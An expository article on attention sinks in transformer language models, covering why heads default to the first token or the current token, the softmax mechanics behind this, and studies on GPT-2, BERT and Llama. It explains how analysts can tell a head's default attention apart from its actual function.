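# Default attention to the first token and the current token, and how to tell it from an attention head's function

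## Attention heads and what they attend to when nothing matches

An attention head is the part of a transformer language model that moves information from one position in a text to another. Models have many heads; GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers often describe a head by where it attends, for example as a head that attends to the preceding word or one that links the object of a sentence to its verb. But many heads perform their function at only some positions. At the others they must still attend to something, usually the first token of the input or the token the head is processing. A picture of a head's attention shows this default attention alongside the attention that reflects the head's function, without distinguishing the two.

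### From tokens to attention weights

Before a transformer processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary normally has about 50,000 entries, according to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. Some developers train their models with a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, in front of the text. In models trained without one, the first token is an ordinary token.

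The model turns each token into a vector, and each layer reads from these vectors and adds its result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The two main kinds of layer are attention layers and MLP layers. MLP layers work on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention heads.

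At each position *i* a head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at position *j*, divided by the square root of the key's length *d*, is the attention score. In models that generate text, a position may draw only on itself and on earlier positions. The software enforces this with a causal mask, which replaces every score for a later position with minus infinity. A softmax then converts the scores into weights, and the head averages the values with those weights:

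$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(s_{il})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

A last matrix maps the average *o* back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds the result there.

The softmax denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the weights at each attending position always add up to 1, and a head cannot give zero attention overall. If all the scores at the hundredth position are equal, each of the hundred visible tokens gets one percent of the attention, and the head outputs the average of their values. To avoid such an even mixture when no token is relevant, the head still has to score some position above the others.

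The attention pattern is the table of these weights, with one row per attending position. The query and key matrices together produce this pattern, which determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues call this half of the head the QK circuit. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. This separation can cause errors. In small models, Elhage and colleagues found that a head which promotes "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also promote "bay" after "keep … in", because the attending token affects only where the head attends, not what it copies from there. For the same reason, when two positions default to putting all their weight on the first token, they receive the same vector from the head, however different their own tokens are.

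### Two kinds of head and a small pattern

A previous-token head attends to the position just before the current one. In a sequence A B … A, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt in which someone loves visiting Aunt Sally and which breaks off at a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally".

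An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the sequence A B … A, the previous-token head writes into the residual stream at B that A came just before. The induction head's key at B carries that information, so the query at the second A, which encodes A, matches the key at B and not the key at the first A. The OV circuit then copies B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of completely random tokens, where they make B more likely after A B … A. The randomness rules out a simpler head that copies whichever earlier token would plausibly come next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates this token-by-token copying from a second route that copies the meaning of a whole span of tokens.

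The table below shows invented attention weights for an induction head on the input BOS A B C A B C. Blank cells are positions that the causal mask blocks.

| Attending token | BOS | A | B | C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | | | | | | |
| A, first | 0.80 | 0.20 | | | | | |
| B, first | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | | | | |
| C, first | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.20 | | | |
| A, second | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.10 | | |
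| B, second | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.10 | |
| C, second | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The left-hand column shows attention to the first token, which stays heavy until a token repeats. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each position's attention to itself. The values 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 in the last three rows form the induction stripe, parallel to the diagonal. Only the stripe is related to copying, and it appears only when its trigger is present, meaning that the current token has occurred before. If the input ended after the first C, the head would attend only to the BOS token and, a little, to the current token.

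A head can shift from the column to the stripe without any internal switch. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting heads, notes that a rule of the form "A if present, otherwise B" only requires the keys of A to score higher than those of B. Suppose 100 tokens are visible, the BOS key scores 8 and all the others score 0. Since exp(8) is about 2,981, the BOS token receives 2,981/3,080 of the attention, or 97 percent. If one of the other tokens then matches with a score of 12, its exponential is about 162,755, so it receives 98 percent and the BOS token drops below 2 percent. It is still unknown how often trained heads work this way. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which hides any competition between keys.

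### Where the idea of a default came from

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) contains an early description of this default attention. Vig built a viewer that shows a model's heads as rows of thumbnails, and many of GPT-2's thumbnails showed all the attention going to the first token. Vig interpreted this as a null pattern, which a head produces when the linguistic property it responds to is missing from the text. The displayed sentence began with the ordinary word "The", so default attention looked the same as attention to that word. Vig suggested giving models a dedicated null position, more to make them easier to interpret than to improve their performance.

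Vig relied only on how the patterns looked. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested a similar idea. BERT is a transformer that attends in both directions and learns by filling in masked words. Its input has one separator token between two passages and another at the end. Clark and colleagues ran the base-sized model, which has 144 heads, on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, each at most 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If attention were spread evenly over 128 tokens, two separators would get about one sixty-fourth of it.

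Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to the separator serves as a "no-op", which lets a head do in effect nothing where its function does not apply. For example, head 8-10 (layer 8, head 10) links direct objects to their verbs. It picks the right verb 86.8 percent of the time, against 40.0 percent for the best rule of the form "always choose the word two places to the left". When the current word is not a noun, and so cannot be a direct object, the head attends mostly to the separator. Heads processing the separator put over 90 percent of their attention on the separators themselves. If some heads were gathering a summary of the segment there for other heads to read, they should attend broadly across the segment instead.

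Their other evidence was a gradient. For every attention weight they computed how strongly BERT's training loss responds to a small change in that weight. From layer 5 onward, which is also where attention to the separator becomes high, the response for separator weights is very small. The formula for the head's output shows what this amounts to. Write *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to the output at position *i*. Then

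$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

and a small gradient means that the separator's value vector is short, or points in a direction to which the loss is insensitive. That fits a no-op well. It does not follow that the head could move its attention off the separator without harm. The weights sum to 1, so whatever leaves the separator goes to some other token, and that token's value may matter a good deal.

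In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured attention to the first token in GPT-2. Because GPT-2 has a causal mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. Over 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 57 percent of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token on average, and in some heads more than 97 percent did. Heads in the initial layers gave it little. Vig and Belinkov called attention to the first token null attention, judged it uninformative, and removed it before computing anything else. Their evidence that it is a default is weaker than Clark and colleagues' evidence for BERT, because they inferred it from where the attention went and did not test how it affects the output. They also briefly noted the other default, attention to the current position, in several heads in the very first layer.

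Removing null attention changes what the remaining statistics describe. One head in layer 5 concentrates on words in repeated phrases, which sounds much like what Elhage and colleagues later called induction. Its entropy of 0.41 is among the lowest in the model, so its attention is sharply focused. But Vig and Belinkov computed entropy after dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights, and they skipped every position that gave the first token over 90 percent of its attention. The figure therefore describes only the remaining positions, which may be a minority for a head that depends on repetition.

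In a census of heads that covers Mistral-7B, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) still excludes this default attention from every category and counts it separately as a head's "rate of abstention".

Most later work uses the idea in the form that Elhage and colleagues gave it. They wrote that heads sometimes use certain tokens as "a kind of default or resting position" when no token matches, and that the value vectors at those positions are small. They therefore preferred to plot value-weighted attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the size of the corresponding value vector. They had also worked out the mechanism of one type of head, the induction head, which the 2019 papers had not done. Because they knew how an induction head finds its match, they could say when it should find none. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends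 to the first token and does nothing.

Some heads default to a token other than the first. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a model counts the characters in a line, describes heads that default to the most recent newline. One of them attends to the newline for roughly the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the preceding four to eight tokens. Other heads shift away from the newline at different distances. Where each head shifts is part of how the model counts, so an analyst who deleted the newline column as uninformative would lose some of the heads' function.

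### One head, several pictures

It is hard to name a head's role from its attention pattern, because the pattern depends on the text, and on any given text the head may be showing only its default attention. This happens even in the two-layer model with no MLP layers studied in the post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The post identifies two induction heads by running the model on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley", a phrase chosen for its repetitions. On a phrase without repetitions, induction heads often just attend to the first token. The two heads work with a previous-token head in the first layer, which mostly attends one position back. But from the word "to" it attends to the current token, and from "Barcelona" it sends a substantial share of its attention to the BOS token, so a reader who looked only at that row could easily mistake the head's role.

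Averaging over many texts helps with this, but it can hide what a head attends to on a particular text. On a text about American politics, another first-layer head in the same model attends to every earlier copy of the word "Democratic". Averaged over a large number of sequences, its attention goes mostly to the current token, with a little on the BOS token and the rest spread thinly over everything else, because the copies appear in different places in each text. The discrepancy is partly harmless here, though the attention pattern alone doesn't show this. In the first layer, a copy of a token supplies the same value as the token itself, so the head's output is about what it would be if the head attended only to the current position.

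An attention pattern that is clearly not a default can also mislead. In Vig and Belinkov's study, the head that best matches grammatical structure, head 11 of layer 4, puts 42 percent of its attention between grammatically related words. It is a previous-token head, so the 42 percent only reflects how often neighboring tokens in their corpus are related.

Elhage and colleagues showed attention patterns on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, but cautioned that patterns on a single passage cannot give much confidence about how a head behaves in general. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that the labels in their diagrams name the role a head plays on the prompt under study, which they do not expect to be its only role. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had described as a component for measuring line width, because it attends from each newline to an earlier one.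 On a broad sample of text, the head also attends from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer has split the year 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

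## Why the first token becomes the default

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80 percent of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the BOS token on a typical prompt. Researchers call a position that collects this much attention, whatever the text, an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues also found that 78 percent of the model's 16,128 heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the BOS token on average over 170 prompts, compared with 46 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 8B.

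Such counts depend heavily on the threshold. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses 0.3, and by that looser standard 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on the first token. On sequences of random tokens 91 percent still do, so the sinks depend little on the meaning of the text. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters.

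### What the first token offers a head

When a head finds no match, the first token and the current token are the only kinds of position it can attend to in every row. The current token is the worse default because its value changes with the text.

The causal mask also makes the first token unusually stable. The token can attend only to itself, so its vectors in every layer depend only on its own token and position. If every text starts with the same BOS marker, a head's key and value for that marker are the same every time. Training can then shape the key so that most queries score high against it, and shape the value so that attending to it adds very little to the head's output.

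Trained models show both adjustments. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys, which by itself would lower its scores. But its direction is much closer to that of the queries, which more than compensates. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) computed the vector that each head in GPT-2 medium adds to the residual stream when it attends only to the BOS token. In the median head, this vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens.

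To see what this does to a head's output, separate the first token from the rest. Write $\bar{o}_i$ for the output that the head would have at position *i* if the first token were absent. Then

$$o_i = \alpha_{i1}\, v_1 + (1 - \alpha_{i1})\, \bar{o}_i$$

When $v_1$ is close to zero, only the second term remains. Attention to the first token then reduces the contributions of all the other tokens without changing their proportions.

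### The score that a match has to beat

Suppose a head can attend to the BOS token, which has a score of 6, and to 50 ordinary tokens, which each have a score of 0. The softmax gives the BOS token 0.89 of the attention. If one of the 50 is a match and scores 10, it gets 0.98, and the BOS token drops to 0.02. If the match is weak and scores only 6, it ties with the BOS token, and each gets 0.47.

The BOS token's score thus acts as a threshold for a match. The ratio of the match's weight to the BOS token's weight is the exponential of the difference between their scores, so a match that scores one point above the BOS token gets 2.7 times its weight, and a match that scores one point below gets 0.37 times its weight. The head therefore shifts its weight gradually, and we should expect weights near one half when a match is doubtful. When the two scores are equal, the head writes the match's value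 at about half strength, because the half of the weight that goes to the BOS token adds almost nothing.

The BOS token's score also has to rise as the text gets longer. Among 5,000 ordinary tokens, a BOS score of 6 gets only 7 percent of the attention. To keep 89 percent, the score would have to be about 10.6, and then a match scoring 10 would fall below the BOS token and get about a third of the attention. Barbero and colleagues therefore expect heads that alternate between a sharp match and the BOS token to lose their sharpness in sufficiently long texts.

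### A task that requires a sink

One way for an attention head to add little to the model's computation is to give the first token a high score. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that, for one simple task, this is the only way a single softmax layer can do it.

Each input in this task is a BOS token followed by tokens with random content, one of which, at a random position, is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after BOS, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output the zero vector. Ran-Milo modeled the task on heads in real models that respond to apostrophes or to code and otherwise attend to the first token. The model is scored by its largest error at any position on any possible input.

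The theorem for one layer says that a small enough error forces a sink. For any tolerances ε and δ there is an error level η such that every one-layer softmax model with an error of at most η has, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs,

$$\alpha_{i1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every non-trigger position } i$$

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a nearly perfect model leaves a fixed share γ of its attention on some ordinary token *x* at a position before the trigger, where it should output zero. Ran-Milo uses very short inputs to rule out the possibility that the contributions of several tokens cancel out. The first position attends only to itself and must also output zero, so the BOS token's value must be close to zero. When only the BOS token and *x* are visible, nothing can therefore cancel *x*'s contribution. Adding more tokens can only lower the weight that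 softmax gives to *x*. Together with a similar step for pairs of tokens, this shows that the weight on *x* times the length of its value vector is at most 4η. The value vector therefore has length at most 4η/γ, which means that the OV circuit has in effect erased *x*.

If this happens with positive probability, it happens to a whole range of ordinary tokens, including two that differ in a single content coordinate. When each of these two tokens comes directly before a trigger, the correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the OV circuit has erased both tokens, so the model's two outputs can differ noticeably only in how much of the trigger's own value they contain, which is variation along a single direction. Since there are at least two content coordinates, the two tokens can be chosen to differ in one that does not lie along that direction, and the model's error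 is then larger than η allows. The head therefore cannot shrink the ordinary tokens' values, because it needs them at the trigger, and it has to withhold attention from those tokens everywhere else. A further argument extends the result to positions after the trigger.

For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that, with high probability, at least one layer puts nearly all its attention on the BOS token at one or more non-trigger positions, on inputs whose trigger is at the third position or later. It does not specify which layer, so it does not show that any particular head in a deep model must default to the first token. In Ran-Milo's experiments, every head developed a strong sink in a model with two layers and two heads per layer, but in a model with four layers and four heads per layer, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention. The models in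 the proof are also simpler than real ones because they have only attention layers, without MLP layers or a residual stream.

The sink is necessary because softmax weights must sum to 1. Ran-Milo showed this by solving the same task with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, keeps positive ones, and divides by the number of visible tokens other than BOS. The query is zero unless the current token is the trigger, so at every other position all scores and weights are zero and the head outputs zero. At the trigger, each token after BOS scores 1 and BOS scores 0, so the head outputs the exact average. This solves the task with zero error without any position attending to BOS.

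Gu and colleagues found the same contrast in models trained on ordinary text. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In models of about 60 million parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 18 percent to 0.4 percent, while the loss on new text hardly changed (3.73 with softmax, 3.70 with the sigmoid). When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, 30 percent of heads had a sink. At a billion parameters, replacing softmax with the unnormalized sigmoid reduced the share from 45 percent to 2.5 percent and slightly raised the loss. This is good evidence that normalization matters outside the synthetic task. An attention gate, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, also lets the head output nothing.

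### How GPT-2 and Llama build the sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model to particular weights. GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, the query bias, to every query of a head. Part of each attention score is therefore the dot product of this bias with the attended token's key, which is the same for every attending position. If this part is large for the first token, every position tends to attend there, regardless of its own content.

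It is large because of how GPT-2 represents position. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector. The first layer's MLP transforms the vector for position 1 into one in which three of the 768 coordinates are more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Such outliers are called massive activations. In the later layers, the query biases and key matrices together weight those three coordinates especially heavily.

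Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 pieces of English, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They changed one part of the model at a time and measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first position, in all layers except the first three and the last.

| Change to the model | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query biases | 0.251 |
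| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-transformed position vectors of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the untransformed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Erase the first token's own vector | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

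Erasing the token itself changes almost nothing, but changing its position vector removes the sink. So in GPT-2 the default depends on the first position, not on which word or marker is there. The explanation is incomplete, because nearly half the sink remains without the query biases. It also doesn't carry over unchanged to other models, since Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models that lack query biases, MLP layers or position vectors also have sinks.

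The Llama models, for example, have no learned position vectors. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. In Llama 2 7B, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), attention to the first token is low in the earliest layers and jumps at around layer 2, the same layer where the first token's residual-stream vector suddenly becomes very long. Gu and colleagues give a likely reason. Before a layer computes keys, it rescales each vector to a standard size. When a few coordinates are huge, the rescaling preserves them and shrinks the others, so the first token's key ends up far from the keys of ordinary tokens.

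The two designs behave differently on texts that repeat a single token. In Llama and Mistral models, every position has the same residual-stream vector, so all positions carry the massive activations and none stands out. The share of heads with a sink falls from over 90 percent to zero. In GPT-2 XL, where each position has its own vector, 62 percent of heads still have a sink.

Training determines whether the default depends on the BOS token. Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token fixed at the front. In models trained with it, 91 percent of heads had a sink at the 0.3 threshold. When they removed the BOS token from the input to these models, the sink disappeared and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. In models trained without a BOS token, 65 percent of heads had a sink on whatever token came first. Anyone who studies the heads of a model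 trained with a BOS token should therefore include it in the input, because omitting it can remove the default and worsen the model's predictions.

### How the sink grows during training

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) followed a sink as it formed in a task small enough to analyze mathematically. Each sequence in their bigram-backcopy task is a BOS token followed by characters. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. After a trigger character ("t", "e" or the space), the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger.

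In a transformer with one attention head and one MLP layer, the MLP layer predicts the ordinary characters, which depend only on the current character. The head does the copying by attending to the preceding character at a trigger. At all other characters, it attends to the BOS token. When Guo and colleagues switched the head off, the copying failed but the ordinary predictions stayed as good as before. They call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

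The model learned both parts of the task almost perfectly within 1,000 training steps. Yet the score of the BOS token kept rising long afterward, and its value vector kept shrinking. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the MLP layer already predicts the ordinary characters correctly. At a non-trigger character the head then adds

$$\frac{e^{a}\,b + u}{e^{a} + n}$$

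where *a* is the BOS token's score, *b* is its value, *n* is the number of other tokens, all with a score of 0, and *u* is the sum of their values. Since the prediction is already right, *u* can only disturb it. Raising *a* dilutes *u*, so training pushes the score up. But the push weakens in proportion to exp(−2*a*) as the disturbance fades, so if the BOS value stays fixed and neutral, the score grows like half the logarithm of training time. Each additional point of score takes about 7.4 times as much training in total.

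A high score in turn leads training to shrink the BOS token's value, because the more attention the token receives, the more any content in its value would disturb the prediction. With a smaller value, attending to the token disturbs the prediction less, which favors a still higher score. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. They also saw the BOS token's value shrink and its scores become nearly the same for all queries during training of the language model OLMo-7B, though the evidence for logarithmic growth was inconclusive there.

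In their solution, the value *b* also settles at a constant minus exp(−*a*) times *u*. The constant raises all characters equally, so it does not affect the prediction, and the rest exactly cancels what leaks through from the other tokens. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in real models, too, the first token's value points slightly against the values of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes the same opposition. It sets the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and concludes that sinks actively suppress information, which it presents as a challenge to the belief that sinks work only by having small values. The result is still compatible with a no-op, since a small opposing value can bring the head's total output closer to zero than a value of exactly zero would.

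This simplified model assumes that *u* is the same at every position, so any score is stable if the value cancels *u*, and a strong sink is not strictly required. In real text, *u* varies by position, and a fixed value cannot cancel it. A fixed value also cannot cancel *u* in Ran-Milo's task, because the content is random.

### Neurons that raise the bar

The bar need not stay at the same height throughout a text. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the MLP layers that change how strongly a later head attends to the BOS token. An active neuron adds a multiple of its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. The head's query matrix $W_Q$ converts that addition into a change in the query, and the dot product of this change with the BOS key gives the change in the BOS score. For output vectors scaled to length 1, their score for a neuron *n* and a head is therefore

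$$h_n = w_{\text{out}}^{\top} W_Q^{\top} k_{\text{BOS}}$$

When active, a neuron with a large positive $h_n$ raises the BOS score, while one with a negative $h_n$ lowers it. Gurnee and colleagues call the first kind an attention deactivation neuron. The formula can only identify candidates, because the same change in the query also alters the scores of all other keys, and softmax depends on the differences between scores.

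They therefore tested candidate neurons by intervention. In GPT-2 medium, they took the highest-scoring layer 4 neuron for one layer 5 head and deleted the neuron's contribution only from that head's input at the current position. Where the neuron had been active, the head's attention to the BOS token fell and its output vector became longer. They show five more such neuron-head pairs.

In the example with 50 ordinary tokens, a match with a score of 8 gets 0.87 of the attention when the BOS score is 6. If a neuron raises the BOS score to 9, the same match gets only 0.27. Heavy attention to the BOS token can thus mean either that the head found no match or that an earlier neuron raised the BOS score above the match's score. The attention pattern alone does not distinguish these cases. Because earlier neurons can change the BOS score, a head's trigger may include conditions that other parts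 of the model detect.

### Does the sink protect the whole network?

Barbero and colleagues explain sinks by their benefit to the whole network. In a deep model with a long input, repeated mixing of information between positions can make their vectors too similar for the model to tell apart. They call this over-mixing. They derive a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another token's final vector. The bound multiplies the attention weights along each path through the layers from one position to the other, then adds up the products for all paths. Attention to the BOS token leaves less weight on the paths between ordinary tokens, so a small change spreads less.

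The paper tests this by changing single words in prompts to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best". The change altered the vectors at other positions much more without the BOS token than with it. This is suggestive, but the larger effect could partly reflect damage from removing the token. In the paper's own small models, removing a BOS token that the model relies on severely damages its predictions.

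Two predictions of the view that sinks limit mixing have better support. Sinks should be more common in models trained on longer texts, and in larger models. In models that all trained on 5 billion tokens, sinks hardly formed when the training texts were 128 tokens long and became much more common with longer ones, although the losses were comparable. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink rises with model size. But we would expect something similar if heads merely need a default. Longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens to ignore, and larger models may have more specialized heads, which would be idle more often.

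One-layer models are better for distinguishing the explanations. Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both obtained strong sinks with a single attention layer, where no repeated mixing can occur, so over-mixing is not necessary for a sink to form. It may still help explain why sinks take up so much of the attention in deep models. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe attention to the BOS token as an approximate no-op. The explanations mostly differ in whether they concern a single head or the whole network.

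### What training conditions change

Gu and colleagues varied the training setup. In their standard run, the sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. It was weaker with a low learning rate and did not form when there was too little training data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the share of heads with a sink from 15 percent with no penalty to 41 percent at a moderate setting. At very high settings, the model learned poorly and had no sink. Weight decay can therefore strengthen sinks, but it doesn't explain why they form, since they also appear without it.

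The training data also affect where the sink forms. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved mostly to the second token. When they put a fixed token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that position. Being the earliest token in the attention window is evidently not enough to make a token the sink. In models where each position can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, the sink stayed on the first token of the whole text. For positions whose window no longer included that token, the earliest token in the window usually did not become the sink instead.

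These experiments mostly show when and where a sink appears, rather than what it is for. To learn more about its purpose, they gave each head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. The sink left the first token entirely and moved to this key, in 73 percent of heads, and the loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra key. An extra learned value without a key had almost no effect on the sink. When they fixed the extra key's value at a nonzero vector instead, increasing the vector's length moved the attention back to the first token. The models evidently need a key that attracts attention and adds little or nothing to the output.

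### Whether a sink can carry information

Some recent work argues that sinks do more than absorb attention, but the causal mask limits what else they can do. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that the BOS token attends only to itself, so its vectors contain nothing about the rest of the input. A head that attends to it can therefore receive only a constant from it.

Adding a constant vector can still be useful. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that serve as no-ops from sinks that broadcast one shared vector to many positions. In its small models, trained on a task for each kind, the no-op sink had a value close to zero. The broadcast sink had a value about as long as those of ordinary tokens, and the head's updates at different positions were nearly all multiples of a single vector. Both kinds can produce a heavy column in an attention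 pattern, but an analyst can tell them apart by measuring the length of the sink's value and how much the head's outputs vary. The median BOS vector that Gurnee and colleagues measured in GPT-2 medium was short, so the typical head there fits the no-op kind, though some heads may not.

If removing a sink damages performance, that is weaker evidence that the sink carries information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026), a study of models that process sound and video as well as text, found that the sinks' keys and values are short but structured. Zeroing the strongest dimension of the keys reduced attention to the sinks and lowered performance on two benchmarks. But moving attention away from a no-op can also do harm, as with BERT's separators, because that attention has to go to other tokens.

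A better test is to remove the content but keep the sink. Gu and colleagues did this with their zero-value key, and the sink was still useful. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) did the same for diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. Adding a sink token improved these models even when its value was zero in every layer.

Zhu and colleagues did the reverse and put content into the BOS token. They let it attend to the whole prompt at one layer while the model reads the prompt. Without retraining, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on four tests with images from 77.3 percent, with the usual prompt to reason step by step, to 78.6 percent. Other models made similar small gains. The BOS token also became less dominant, and attention shifted toward the prompt. This fits the results with the lengthened values, where a sink attracted less attention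 once its value contributed to the output.

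## Why some heads fall back on the current token

A head that attends to the first token receives nearly the same short vector every time. Some heads attend to the current token instead. This also moves no information between positions, but the head's output still depends on the text because it reads the current token's value vector.

### What a head writes when it attends to itself

When a position gives itself all the attention, the weighted average has only one term, $v_i$. If $x_i$ is the vector that the head reads at position *i*, the head adds

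$$W_O v_i = W_O W_V\, x_i$$

to the residual stream, where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are its value and output matrices. This is a fixed linear function of the current token's vector. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, state it as a theorem for heads whose mask lets each token see only itself. Such a head acts like a small MLP layer, since both transform each position separately. But an MLP layer has a nonlinear step between its matrices, which this head lacks. In GPT-2 small, the head's output can also vary in only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

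A head that divides its attention between itself and a token with a value of zero does have a nonlinear step. Suppose that only these two tokens are visible, that the current token scores 0 and the other token scores −*x*, and that the current token's value is the number *x*. The softmax gives the current token a weight of 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), so the head outputs

$$\frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the SiLU function, which many models use as the nonlinear step in their MLP layers. At *x* = 3 the weight is 0.95 and the output is 2.86, while at *x* = −3 the weight is 0.05 and the output is −0.14. Huben and Morris use this construction to prove that a head can exactly reproduce an MLP neuron. The construction needs an unusual mask, so it isn't evidence that trained heads do this. But it means that a pattern split between the BOS column and the diagonal could be a computation on the current token,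 not just a mixture of two defaults.

In some trained heads, almost every token attends to itself. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) reports such diagonal heads in the first and last layers of Gemma 7B and in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The paper compares these heads to a residual connection, which carries each vector past a layer unchanged. It leaves open why the model learns a second such path and suggests that it may be a training "bug". The comparison is loose, because the head adds a transformed copy of the vector, which may be useful in itself.

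### Hard and soft switches

In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026), Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues distinguish two ways of switching a head off. With a hard attention switch, the head outputs zero at some positions; with a soft attention switch, it outputs either zero or the current token's own vector at those positions. Both stop the exchange between tokens, but only the hard switch guarantees that the residual stream stays unchanged. Read strictly, the definition of the soft switch is too narrow to cover real diagonal heads, because they write a linear function of the vector rather than the vector itself.

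A head could in principle output zero without a sink, either by attending to the current token, where its value is zero, or by mixing earlier tokens whose values cancel. Súkeník and colleagues prove that neither is possible in an optimal model if the BOS token's value is zero and certain geometric conditions hold.

One condition is that the head's outputs, taken over all the training data, span as many dimensions as its inputs. Every output is a mixture of values, so the OV circuit then cannot map any nonzero combination of inputs to zero. In particular, no ordinary token has a value of zero, so a head that attends to the current token always writes something. The other condition is that the token vectors in each text are either linearly independent or all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Either way, no weighted average of the vectors is zero, so no weighted average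 of their values is zero either. The head can therefore write nothing only by attending to the BOS token. Ran-Milo's necessity theorem follows from a more general version of this result.

It is less clear how well real models meet these conditions. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B, every other token's vector points away from the BOS token's, so the tokens lie on one side of a plane. The value vectors in these layers also come close to the highest possible rank, but Súkeník and colleagues measured this rank only on texts with as many tokens as the value vector has dimensions. In GPT-2 small, a head compresses 768 dimensions into 64, so its OV circuit must erase most directions. In a text of more than 64 tokens, the values cannot all be linearly independent, so cancellation may be possible. The result is most convincing for a head that needs the full range of its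 values at other positions, because such a head cannot also make them vanish when it is inactive.

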